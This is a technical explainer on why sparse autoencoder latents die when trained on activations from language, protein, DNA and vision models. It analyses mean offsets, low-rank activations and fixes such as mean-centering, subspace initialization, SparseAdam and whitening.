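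Suppose $d$ is 768, the first entry of every activation is about 1,000, and the other entries vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Before training, the biases are zero and each encoder direction is a random vector of length one. If a latent's first encoder weight is 0.01, the first entry adds about 10 to its pre-activation on every input. The other entries together add an amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the latent always fires. If the weight is −0.01, the first entry subtracts about 10 and the latent never fires.

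Only a latent whose first weight is very close to zero can respond to what the input contains. Over 100,000 inputs, the other entries raise a pre-activation by at most about 4.3, so a latent with a first weight below −0.0043 never fires. The weights of a random unit vector in 768 dimensions are typically about 0.036 in size, roughly eight times that threshold. As a result, about 45% of the latents start dead, about 45% fire on every input, and only about 9% respond to the input's content.

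The same thing happens with any set of activations whose mean $\mu$ is not zero. While the biases are still zero, the pre-activation of latent $i$ splits into two parts:

$$a_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every input and depends on how the encoder direction lines up with the mean. The signal varies with the input. To compare their sizes, Simon and colleagues define outlier severity as

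$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations of the $d$ dimensions. In the example above, $\gamma$ is about 36. It doesn't matter how many dimensions share the offset. Ten dimensions with a mean of 316 each give the same $\gamma$ as one dimension with a mean of 1,000.

### How many latents start dead

We can use $\gamma$ alone to estimate what fraction of ReLU latents are dead at initialization. When the dimension $d$ is high, the dot product of a random unit vector and a fixed vector of length $L$ is approximately normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation $L/\sqrt{d}$.

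The shifts of different latents therefore follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. For the same reason, the signal of a typical latent has standard deviation $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Over $N$ examples, the largest signal is about $C$ times this standard deviation, where $C$ is the value that one in $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution exceeds. For $N$ = 100,000, $C$ is 4.26.

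A ReLU latent is dead if even its largest signal cannot make up for a negative shift, which means that

$$w_i \cdot \mu < -C\,\frac{\lVert\sigma\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Dividing both sides by the standard deviation of the shifts turns the right-hand side into $-C/\gamma$, and $d$ cancels out. If $\Phi(z)$ is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, then

$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

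When $\gamma$ is close to zero, almost no latents start dead. When $\gamma$ is very large, only the sign of the shift matters. Half of the latents have a negative shift, so the dead fraction approaches 50%.

TopK is harsher, because a latent must exceed a cutoff above zero, the level that only $k$ of the $n$ latents reach. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that the signal can barely change their order, and nearly the same $k$ latents fire on every input. The cutoff is then almost constant, at $t_k$ standard deviations of the shift, where $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$. Putting this cutoff in place of zero in the ReLU derivation gives

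$$P(\text{dead under TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

This is the total dead fraction of a TopK autoencoder, including latents whose pre-activations are always negative. With the default settings of Simon and colleagues, $k$ is 64 and $n$ is 8,192, so $t_k$ is 2.42. At $\gamma = 5$, $C/\gamma$ is 0.85, so the ReLU formula gives $\Phi(-0.85)$, or 20%, and the TopK formula gives $\Phi(1.57)$, or 94%. This means 20% of the latents can never have a positive pre-activation, another 74% sometimes have one but never reach the cutoff, and 6% can fire.

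| $\gamma$ | Pre-activation always negative | Dead under TopK | Latents that can fire, out of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% | 1,300 |
| 5 | 20% | 94% | 480 |
| 8 | 30% | 97% | 240 |
| 15 | 39% | 98% | 130 |
| 30 | 44% | 99% | 90 |
| very large | 50% | 99.2% | 64 |

The TopK formula is accurate only for $\gamma$ above about 3. Below that, the signal also spreads out the pre-activations and raises the cutoff, so the true dead fraction is higher than the formula gives. The formula also implies that adding latents helps little while the offset remains. At $\gamma = 5$, a dictionary 16 times larger with the same $k$ would start with only about twice as many latents that can fire.

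### The formulas on synthetic and real activations

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic activations, where they could set $\gamma$ directly. They generated 50-dimensional data from 100 known feature directions, with 5 active in each example, and added a constant to one dimension. The dead fraction always rose as they increased the constant, and the predicted curve for ReLU closely matched the count of dead latents. When they held the mean fixed and varied the standard deviations instead, the results fell on the same curves. This is good evidence that the dead fraction depends on the ratio of the two, not on either alone.

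They also measured $\gamma$ and the initial dead fraction on 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation was 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ordering the layers by $\gamma$ also orders them by dead fraction.) They fitted nothing to the data, so the correlations measure how well $\gamma$ predicts the order. But the 454 combinations come from only 19 models, and neighbouring layers of a model tend to have similar activations, so they amount to fewer than 454 independent tests.

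A few very long activations inflate $\sigma$ and make $\gamma$ look too small. Changing an activation's length scales all of its pre-activations by the same factor, so their order stays the same and the same latents fire under TopK. Simon and colleagues therefore rescale every activation to a common length before measuring $\gamma$, though they train the autoencoders on the original activations. For DINOv3-7B, a large vision model, rescaling raised $\gamma$ by a factor of 5.3 in the median layer. Without it, layers with higher $\gamma$ appeared to have fewer dead latents.

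On some layers, fewer latents were dead than the ReLU formula predicts. The formula assumes that the signal follows a bell curve, but some real activations have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. In layer 8 of ESM3, the largest signal in 100,000 examples was about 4.5 standard deviations, close to the expected 4.26. In layer 29, the median latent's largest signal was 8.0 standard deviations. A latent with a shift of −6 standard deviations would be dead in layer 8, but in layer 29 a few unusual inputs would make it fire.

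The ReLU formula therefore works best as an upper limit on the number of dead latents. Simon and colleagues found it was within 1% of the actual count for layers with nearly bell-shaped activations and 5% to 9% too high for the layers with the heaviest tails. However, the latents it wrongly predicts to be dead may be of little use if they fire on only a handful of inputs in 100,000.

### Why some latents return quickly and others don't

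Training can in principle remove the shift by moving the autoencoder's input bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ to the mean, because the encoder subtracts this bias from every activation. In the synthetic experiments, this took a few hundred thousand steps at low $\gamma$, but at $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

Simon and colleagues explain the delay by following the two kinds of dead latent separately. At $\gamma = 20$, nearly all the dead-by-TopK latents returned within about 200,000 steps. The latents that fire on every input at the start are those most closely aligned with the mean, and they quickly learn to reproduce it in the output. Because their decoder directions have length one, their values must grow large to reproduce the mean, which raises the cutoff. Once they reproduce nearly all of it, their values shrink and the cutoff falls, so latents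 whose pre-activations were positive but too small can fire.

The dead-by-ReLU latents returned much more slowly, and some were still dead after 2 million steps. A lower cutoff doesn't help a latent whose pre-activation is always negative, so only a change in the input bias can bring it back. To check this, Simon and colleagues froze the bias during training. The dead-by-TopK latents returned almost as before, but the pre-activations of the dead-by-ReLU latents did not change. This is strong evidence that dead-by-ReLU latents recover through changes in the bias.

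The formula gives a rough idea of how far the bias has to move. If the bias has covered a fraction $f$ of the distance to the mean, the remaining shift equals the shift at outlier severity $(1-f)\gamma$. At $\gamma = 20$, the bias had covered about 90% of the distance after 2 million steps, which leaves an effective $\gamma$ of 2. The share of latents with permanently negative pre-activations should by then have fallen from 42% to about 2%. At $\gamma = 30$ and above, the bias had covered only 50% to 70% of the distance. For $\gamma = 30$ this leaves an effective $\gamma$ of 9 to 15, so 32% to 39% of latents should still be dead, compared with 44% at the start.

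The bias is slow because, unlike an encoder weight, it is not multiplied by the input. When the input is large, a tiny change to a weight has a large effect, but the bias must cover the whole distance in small steps. Adam moves each entry of the bias by roughly one learning rate per step. Even at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the highest that Simon and colleagues tried, an entry can move by only about 100 in 100,000 steps, while the mean activation of AlphaFold3 has a length of about 80,000. Consistent with this estimate, they found that after 100,000 steps the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the distance on AlphaFold3, ESM3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5.

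The second reason is that the live latents learn the mean before the bias does. Once they reproduce it, the remaining error barely pushes the bias in a consistent direction. When Simon and colleagues froze all the latents at $\gamma = 20$ and trained only the bias, the bias covered 99% of the distance in about 120,000 steps, compared with about 87% in a million steps of normal training.

$\gamma$ determines how many latents start dead, but the absolute length of the mean has a large effect on how long they stay dead. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have $\gamma$ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of latents dead, as the formula predicts. The mean activation is about 160 times shorter in the ESM3 layer than in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 83% of latents were dead on ESM3 and still 98% on AlphaFold3.

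If this is right, dividing all activations by a single constant should speed up recovery without changing the number of latents that start dead, because it shortens the mean but leaves $\gamma$ the same. Anthropic's recipes include this scaling for a different reason, so that one value of the sparsity penalty suits models of different sizes.

### Latents that die while others revive

The fall in the cutoff also kills some latents. As the values of the latents that reproduce the mean shrink, the same downward pressure pushes the pre-activations of some latents below zero on every input. These latents, which were alive or dead-by-TopK, become dead-by-ReLU. Simon and colleagues call this collateral death.

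More latents move from dead-by-TopK to dead-by-ReLU as $\gamma$ rises. At $\gamma = 8$, the dead-by-TopK share fell by 61 percentage points as the cutoff collapsed, and almost no latents became dead-by-ReLU. At $\gamma = 14$, the dead-by-TopK share fell by 52 points and the dead-by-ReLU share rose by 15. At $\gamma = 30$, the first fell by 32 points and the second rose by 31, so the total hardly changed even though a third of the dictionary had moved from one group to the other. Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed the same pattern: the dead-by-TopK share fell by 79 points and the dead-by-ReLU share rose by 76.

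As the bias moves towards the mean activation, it can worsen the problem before reducing it. It raises the pre-activations of latents that point away from the mean but lowers those of latents that point towards it. If one of these lowered pre-activations has just dropped below zero, it keeps falling. When the bias was frozen, such pre-activations stayed near zero.

### When AuxK helps and when it fails

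Gao and colleagues use an auxiliary loss, AuxK, to give dead latents a gradient. Simon and colleagues' implementation sets negative pre-activations to zero before computing this loss, so a latent whose pre-activation is always negative gets no gradient from it. Of the dead latents, only those that are dead-by-TopK get a gradient from AuxK, and they became active again about as quickly without it.

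AuxK nevertheless reduced the number of dead-by-ReLU latents in the synthetic experiments by preventing collateral death. The extra gradient helped dead-by-TopK latents settle above zero while the cutoff was falling, so fewer of them ended up permanently negative. Up to $\gamma = 20$, this kept collateral death close to zero. The bias moved towards the mean at nearly the same pace with and without AuxK, so a faster bias does not explain the reduction.

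Once $\gamma$ reaches about 25, the cutoff falls too steeply for AuxK to keep these latents above zero, and by $\gamma = 30$ collateral death was as common with AuxK as without it. At these high values, most of the dead-by-ReLU latents were also dead from the start, so AuxK could never act on them.

These boundaries come from synthetic data and may not apply to real models, where AuxK may not be enough even when $\gamma$ is moderate. In the main synthetic experiments, Simon and colleagues raised $\gamma$ by making the mean longer, so the two increased together, but real models can combine a moderate $\gamma$ with a very large mean. AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15, which is within the range where AuxK worked well on synthetic data, but 72% of its latents were dead in runs with auxiliary losses. On layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, AuxK lowered the dead fraction from around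 75% to around 25%, where it levelled off.

Ghost grads, another auxiliary loss, also failed to revive latents that the offset had killed. Simon and colleagues have not established why, but they suspect that the gradient is too weak, because it shrinks exponentially as the pre-activation becomes more negative.

### Starting the bias at the mean

If the bias takes too long to reach the mean, the simplest solution is to start it there. This is called mean-centering. Before training, the researcher estimates the centre of the activations from a sample and copies it into $b_{\text{pre}}$. The pre-activation is then

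$$a_i = w_i \cdot (x - \mu) + b_i$$

which has no shift. The autoencoder needs no extra computation when it runs, and training can still adjust the bias afterwards.

Simon and colleagues report that, without any auxiliary loss, mean-centering cut the share of latents dead at initialization from 83% to almost none on ESM3, and from 98% to less than 5% on AlphaFold3. The 83% figure is uncertain, because an appendix gives it as the dead fraction of layer 9 after training and puts that layer's starting value at about 98%. On layer 24 of ESM3, the dead fraction with mean-centering stayed near zero throughout training, compared with around 75% for the baseline and 25% with AuxK.

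The surviving latents also matched the true features more closely with centering. For synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$, Simon and colleagues compared each true feature direction with the most similar direction the autoencoder had learned. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without.

For ESM3, they counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one latent could detect with an F1 score above 0.7. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that the latent detects.)

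| Dictionary size | Concepts found by the baseline | Concepts found with mean-centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The centred autoencoder found 100 concepts with 2,048 latents, more than the 73 that the baseline found with 8,192. Quadrupling the baseline's dictionary added only 12 concepts, as one would expect if most of the added latents were dead. Simon and colleagues chose the 187 concepts from 833 for having been at least moderately detectable in an earlier protein model, so they are not a neutral sample. But both kinds of autoencoder were tested on the same list, so the comparison is fair.

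They also scored each latent by how similar a separate model judged the inputs that activate it most to be. On ESM3, about 1,500 of the baseline's 8,192 latents scored above zero, compared with roughly 5,000 of the centred autoencoder's. The centred autoencoder's remaining 3,000 or so latents show that a latent can be alive without responding to anything coherent.

### Which centre to use

The mean is sometimes a poor estimate of the centre, because in some models a few tokens have extremely long activation vectors that pull it away from where most activations lie. Simon and colleagues instead use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. It is much less sensitive to extreme values because it does not square the distances, as the mean does. They compute it from just 500 tokens.

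The choice made little difference for 15 of their 19 models. For the other four, two vision models and two versions of the language model ModernBERT, they compared the dead fractions at initialization on the layer where the choice mattered most:

| Model | No centering | Average | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
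| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

On three of the four models, subtracting the mean was worse than not centering at all. Anyone who tried only this simplest form of mean-centering on one of those three would reasonably have concluded that mean-centering does not work.

Some common preprocessing steps sound like mean-centering but leave the offset in place. For example, Gao and colleagues subtract the mean "over the $d_{\text{model}}$ dimension" before they scale each activation to length one. This mean is the average of the entries within a single activation, whereas mean-centering subtracts a separate average for each dimension, taken over many tokens. If an activation has entries 100, 1, −2 and 1, the average entry is 25, and subtracting it gives 75, −24, −27 and −24. If the first entry is near 100 on every token, it is still near 75 on every token after the subtraction.

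LayerNorm also subtracts this within-token average, then rescales the result. In experiments by Simon and colleagues, it reduced the fraction of dead latents on ESM3 to about 20%, but the autoencoder found fewer biological concepts than the baseline did.

### An inconsistent habit

Mean-centering was in use before this explanation of why it works. The encoder in *Towards Monosemanticity* subtracted the decoder's bias from the data, as Anthropic noted in February 2024, and according to Simon and colleagues that bias started at the mean. Gao and colleagues kept the subtraction and remarked that it helps training, but did not test its effect separately. Anthropic dropped the subtraction in its April 2024 recipe and started the encoder and decoder biases at zero.

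Under the April recipe, which also does without resampling, a latent that starts with a permanently negative pre-activation has no way back, because the encoder no longer subtracts a bias that could shift its pre-activations. Since fewer than 1% of latents ended up dead all the same, the offset in Anthropic's models was probably small. For Anthropic's window of 10 million samples, $C$ is about 5.2, and the ReLU formula then gives a dead fraction under 1% only if $\gamma$ is below about 2.2. (Heavy tails would allow a somewhat higher value.)

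Anthropic's January 2025 recipe instead uses a sample of the data to set each latent's initial offset $b_i$ so that every latent fires equally often. A latent with a shift of −10 gets an offset large enough to cancel it, and a latent with a shift of +10 gets a negative one. This corrects the shifts but leaves the mean in the data. Since the decoder's bias still starts at zero, the latents must reproduce the mean themselves until that bias has learned it. Anthropic has not published a test of this step alone.

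### What mean-centering leaves unsolved

For many language models, training revives initially dead latents even without mean-centering. Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead latents on every language model in their main comparison, and centering changed little for GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of small open models. Some language models do start with many dead latents. On one layer of ModernBERT, centering reduced the fraction of latents dead at the start from 67.5% to zero. But these latents evidently recover in training when the settings are right.

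The offset also cannot fully explain why about 65% of latents were dead in the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. That autoencoder used ReLU, and a mean offset can make at most about half of ReLU latents start dead. At least some of the latents counted as dead must have died for another reason, such as the sparsity penalty, or fired too rarely to be counted as alive.

Centering also does not prevent latents from dying later. Simon and colleagues trained centered ReLU autoencoders on activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5, using sparsity penalties of different strengths. No latents were dead at the start, but with the strongest penalty about 80% were dead by the end of training.

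With JumpReLU, the results depended on how extreme the activations were. Centering reduced the dead fraction from 62.8% to zero on DINOv2-L, a vision model, and from 67.7% to zero on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The dead fraction also fell to zero on AlphaFold3 and on Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, but only because more than 640 latents fired per input, ten times the sparsity target of 64. A dead fraction of zero means little there, since keeping every latent alive is easy when nothing limits how many can fire.

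TopK does enforce the limit, and with TopK, centering left few latents dead at initialization on the main layer of every model except Evo1. On Evo1's main layer, 73% were still dead because nearly all the variation in the model's activations lies along a few directions.

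## Low-rank activations and the fixes for them

Low-rank activations vary along far fewer directions than they have dimensions. Evo1, the DNA model that mean-centering could not fix, has activations with 4,096 dimensions, but Simon and colleagues found that 4 directions hold 99% of their variance. Centering shifts the mean of the activations to zero but doesn't change how much they vary along each direction, so it can't solve this problem.

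### How a few strong directions silence most latents

Suppose mean-centred activations have a total variance $V$, spread equally over $r$ of the $d$ directions. A random encoder direction of length one has, on average, a fraction $r/d$ of its squared length in those $r$ directions, each of which has variance $V/r$. The variance of the latent's pre-activation is therefore, on average,

$$\frac{r}{d} \times V \times \frac{1}{r} = \frac{V}{d}$$

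A latent whose encoder direction lies entirely within the $r$ directions has variance $V/r$, which is $d/r$ times the variance of a latent with a random encoder direction. For $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 4$, it is 1,024 times as large. The random latent has less variance because its encoder direction lies almost entirely in dimensions where the activations don't vary.

Before training, every random latent has this handicap, so under TopK the winners depend on chance differences. Let $p_i$ be the part of latent $i$'s encoder direction that lies along the $r$ active directions, multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$ so that each entry is roughly standard normal. On an input that points in direction $u$, the latent's pre-activation is proportional to $p_i \cdot u$. Across latents these values follow a bell curve, and only those above $t_k$, the same cutoff as in the TopK formula for a mean offset, fire. No input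 can raise $p_i \cdot u$ above the length of $p_i$, which gives

$$P(\text{dead}) \approx P(\lVert p_i \rVert < t_k) = P(\chi^2_r < t_k^2)$$

where $\chi^2_r$ is a sum of $r$ squared standard normal variables. With 64 of 8,192 latents firing, $t_k$ is again 2.42.

| Active directions $r$ | Dead before training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 4 | 79% |
| 6 | 56% |
| 10 | 17% |

With one active direction, only the 64 latents that point most strongly one way and the 64 that point most strongly the other way can ever fire. Each extra direction gives other latents a chance to win on some inputs. (The formula assumes that the data contain inputs in every direction, so the figure for 10 directions would be several points higher in a sample of 100,000.)

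The estimate for four directions only roughly matches the 73% measured on Evo1, because Evo1's four directions are not equally strong and the remaining 1% of the variance also affects the ranking.

In Evo1, Simon and colleagues found that the median variance of pre-activations was 2.9 times higher for live latents than for dead ones. Variance alone did not determine which latents were dead. A latent with a fairly strong signal may never fire if a stronger latent rises and falls with it, and a weaker latent can fire on inputs where the dominant ones have moderate values. Training reduced the number of dead latents only slightly, and about 58% of latents were still dead at the end.

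Milder cases occur in layer 1 of the vision model DINOv3-7B and the protein models ESM3, ESM2-3B and ProGen2-base, where 21% to 26% of latents were dead at initialization after centering.

### The effective rank of attention outputs

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* found a less extreme version of the problem in ordinary language models. Each layer of these models has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream.

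The paper measures how many directions an activation really uses by its effective rank. Let $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ be the singular values of a matrix of centred activations, which are proportional to the standard deviations along its principal components. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_j$, and the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big)$$

If activations are equally strong in $m$ directions and zero in the rest, their effective rank is $m$. In samples of 10 million activations, the effective rank was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

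A second test measured how many of an activation's directions Llama-3.1-8B needs to predict the next word. Replacing an activation with zeros makes the predictions worse. For an attention output, restoring only the strongest 39.1% of directions reversed over 99% of that damage. The same recovery took 95.3% of directions for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream.

Much of the compression comes from the attention block's output matrix, which combines the results of the attention heads. In the weakest directions of the output, this matrix shrinks the signal more than the heads do. The paper calls low rank in attention outputs universal, but its appendix includes two cases where the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output. In Qwen3-4B, the effective rank was 990 for the residual stream and 1,122 for the attention output. The other case was Qwen3-8B on computer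 code.

To connect rank with dead latents, the paper examined Llama Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The activations with the lowest effective rank, namely all the attention outputs and the last two MLP outputs, had the most dead latents. New autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on attention outputs, gave these dead fractions:

| Layer | Effective rank, out of 4,096 | 32 firing per token | 64 | 128 |
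|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |

Effective rank distinguishes attention outputs from the residual stream well, but it is a poor predictor of how many latents die in individual layers. With 64 or 128 latents firing per token, layer 23 has more dead latents than layer 15 despite its higher rank. In the residual stream, layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank (3,611 and 3,634), but layer 15 has far more dead latents when 32 fire per token.

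The paper leaves the causal mechanism open, and the calculation for Evo1 does not apply here. With about 2,500 active directions, chance differences average out, so the signal variance of random latents differs by only about 2%. Most of these latents should be able to fire at the start, but they may die during training. A latent that rotates fully into the span of the active directions can reach up to 1.6 times its original signal variance (again $d/r$), and TopK then lets it keep improving while other latents fall behind.

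A mean offset in the activations may also contribute. The paper measures effective rank on centred activations but trains its autoencoders on uncentred ones and initialises all their biases to zero.

### Starting latents where the activations vary

If random latents waste much of their length on weak directions, one remedy is to start them in the strong ones. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* calls its method for this Active Subspace Initialization (ASI). It has four steps:

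1. Collect a sample of activations and subtract its mean.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition and keep the $d_{\text{init}}$ strongest directions, as the columns of a matrix $U$.
3. Draw random decoder directions and project each one onto these directions, replacing $v_i$ with $UU^{\top}v_i$.
4. Copy each decoder direction to the encoder.

Training then runs as usual, with no extra loss term, and the latents can leave the subspace. The default $d_{\text{init}}$ is 768 out of 4,096 dimensions, and values from 256 to 2,048 also worked. Projecting onto 768 random directions made results worse, so the benefit comes from choosing the right directions rather than just using fewer.

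The projection may also reduce the damage from a mean offset. It confines each encoder direction to the chosen subspace, so the encoder does not respond to any part of the mean outside that subspace. A comparison with mean-centred autoencoders would show how much of the benefit comes from this.

The paper compared ASI with an unmodified TopK autoencoder and with AuxK. All the dictionaries in the table were trained on attention outputs and have 32,768 latents, 50 of which fire per token. The error is the normalized squared reconstruction error.

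| Model and layer | Dead: TopK | Dead: AuxK | Dead: ASI | Error: TopK | Error: AuxK | Error: ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 7 | 25,836 | 98 | 5,308 | 0.329 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 16,144 | 55 | 4 | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 23 | 15,542 | 332 | 27 | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.201 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 | 19,048 | 4 | 7 | 0.312 | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-8B, 26 | 16,286 | 66 | 566 | 0.3009 | 0.2813 | 0.2809 |

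Both methods revive most of the dictionary or keep it alive. AuxK leaves fewer dead latents in three of the five cases, but ASI has the lower error in all five, by 3% on layer 7 of Llama and by 0.1% on layer 26 of Qwen. Fifteen repeat runs on layer 15 of Llama confirmed that the difference there was not due to the random seed.

In the paper's test, reconstruction error in the 3,328 weak directions alone was slightly lower with ASI (0.00334) than without it (0.00350), even though ASI starts every latent in the other 768. The extra live latents were also about as easy to interpret. In a blind rating of 50 latents from each autoencoder, 31 of the ASI latents and 30 of the ordinary ones had a clear pattern with at most two exceptions.

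ASI makes little difference on the residual stream of layer 15, where the activations already fill most of the space. It fails under schedules that begin with many latents firing. For those schedules, the paper recommends training on activations reduced to their strongest principal components until the code is sparse, then folding the reduction into the weights and continuing to train in the full space.

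### Loss per live latent

The paper then varied the dictionary size from about 16,000 latents to a million on layer 15 of Llama, with the other settings fixed. ASI had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and AuxK at every size, but in the largest dictionaries it left more latents dead than AuxK did.

To explain how ASI could have more dead latents and still reconstruct better, the paper plotted error against the number of live latents instead of the dictionary size. For the same number of live latents, ASI had the lowest error and AuxK the highest. The paper concludes that the latents AuxK revives contribute little to reconstruction.

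This comparison is somewhat unfair to AuxK. An ordinary TopK autoencoder with a million latents, 87% of them dead, has about 130,000 live ones left from a million candidates, whereas an AuxK autoencoder with 130,000 live latents may have started with hardly more than that. The TopK autoencoder's live latents are therefore likely to be better on average, even if AuxK does no harm to latents.

However, selection cannot explain the whole difference between AuxK and ASI. At 32,768 latents on layer 15, both methods keep more than 99.8% of the dictionary alive, so neither has much of a surplus to select from, but ASI still has lower error. There is good evidence that the average live latent reduces error more with ASI than with AuxK, but the size of this advantage at a million latents is less certain.

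### Stale momentum in very large dictionaries

According to the abstract of *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, the subspace method (ASI) reduces dead latents from 87% to below 1% in a dictionary of a million latents. But in the detailed results, ASI alone still left many latents dead at that size, and the fraction fell below 1% only when SparseAdam also replaced Adam.

The second change addresses stale momentum, the outsized update that Adam gives a latent when it fires after a long inactive period. The paper attributes this to momentum that "continues to accumulate" while the latent is inactive, which is not quite right for Adam. An inactive latent has no gradient to accumulate. The update is outsized because the average that Adam divides by has decayed.

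SparseAdam leaves a latent's weights and both of its moving averages unchanged on steps where its gradient is zero, so the latent stops moving as soon as it stops firing. When it fires again, Adam's divisor still reflects the size of its earlier gradients. A single firing after a long gap moves the weights by at most about one learning rate, compared with about 32 learning rates under ordinary Adam.

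This matters more in larger dictionaries, as a rough estimate shows. The paper used batches of 4,096 tokens with 50 latents firing on each, or about 205,000 firings per batch. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, an average latent fires 12 times per batch, and one that is a hundred times rarer fires once in 8 batches. In a dictionary of a million, a latent a hundred times rarer than average fires once in about 500 batches. If the rare latent's gradient is the same size each time, one firing under Adam moves its weights by about 3 times the learning rate in the small dictionary and about 20 times in the large one.

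Combining ASI and SparseAdam also gave the lowest error at the largest sizes. The paper describes results only for the two together, so it is unclear how far SparseAdam alone would reduce the 87%. Miscounting rare latents as dead probably does not distort these figures much, because even in the million-latent dictionary, an average latent fires about 500 times in the paper's 10-million-token window.

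### Where subspace initialization stops working

Simon and colleagues found that ASI, at the recommended settings, did not meaningfully reduce the number of dead latents on Evo1 or the other layers where centering had failed. A 768-dimensional subspace still contains the few directions that dominate, so the latents best aligned with those still activate in place of the others. On Evo1, only $d_{\text{init}}$ values of 1 or 2 gave a low dead fraction. At 1, all the latents start out along a single line, and at 2 they start out in a plane, which defeats the purpose of having thousands of them.

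This limits the claim that ASI works over a wide range of $d_{\text{init}}$, but does not contradict it. The method needs a large set of directions with similar variance, which attention outputs have and Evo1 lacks. The limit may already be visible in the original results, where ASI left 16% of latents dead at layer 7 of Llama, which has the lowest effective rank of the three layers tested. The paper suggests that a fixed $d_{\text{init}}$ of 768 may not have suited that layer.

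The gap between the two settings is smaller than it appears from the published numbers. Simon and colleagues contrast effective ranks of 3 to 31 on their problem layers with 1,000 to 2,400 for attention outputs, but they compute effective rank from variances, whereas *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* uses singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. Because variances are squared standard deviations, they give more weight to the strong directions and produce a lower effective rank. For example, if ten of 100 dimensions have a standard deviation of 10 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1, the effective rank is 57 by singular values and 16 by variances. The layers are still very different, but a threshold from one paper doesn't apply to a measurement made the other way.

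### Whitening

Principal component analysis (PCA) whitening rotates the centred activations so that each coordinate is one principal component, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Every direction then has a variance of 1, so randomly initialised latents all receive equally strong signals.

Simon and colleagues found that whitening reduced the dead fraction at initialization to zero on the worst layer of every model they tested, including Evo1. They also applied whitening gradually, by raising each variance $\lambda_j$ to the power $1-\alpha$ and increasing $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Evo1's dead fraction fell steadily from 73% and reached zero at an $\alpha$ of about 0.6. This is strong evidence that the uneven variance causes the deaths, and it suggests that partial whitening may be enough. Rescaling the original coordinates without the rotation only reduced Evo1's dead fraction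 to 49%, because its high-variance directions are spread across many coordinates.

They recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimensions. Of the 19 layers they list, eight are below that threshold, but three of those had no more than 2.3% dead latents after centering alone. Counting the dead latents of an untrained autoencoder is a more direct way to tell whether a layer needs whitening, and it takes only one pass over some data.

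Whitening has a cost, because it usually changes what the autoencoder is trained to do. If $e_j$ is the reconstruction error along principal component $j$, the two losses are

$$\text{original: } \sum_j e_j^2 \qquad\qquad \text{whitened: } \sum_j \frac{e_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Suppose one component has a variance of 1,000 and another a variance of 1, and the autoencoder fails to reconstruct a tenth of the variance in each. Without whitening, these errors add 100 and 0.1 to the loss. After whitening, they add 0.1 each. Whitening therefore gives weak directions as much weight in the loss as strong ones, even if the weak ones are mostly noise.

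An autoencoder can be trained on whitened input with the original loss. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) does this by converting the output back to the original scale before computing the reconstruction error. On two small language models, autoencoders trained this way explained about 5% less of the variance than ordinary ones, but their best single latent was about 7% more accurate at detecting a given concept. Whitening also made ReLU autoencoders better at isolating concepts from one another, but did not significantly change the results of TopK autoencoders on those tests. Simon and colleagues attribute these gains to the reweighted loss, which cannot be right if the output was converted back first. The study's five measures do not include a count of dead latents.

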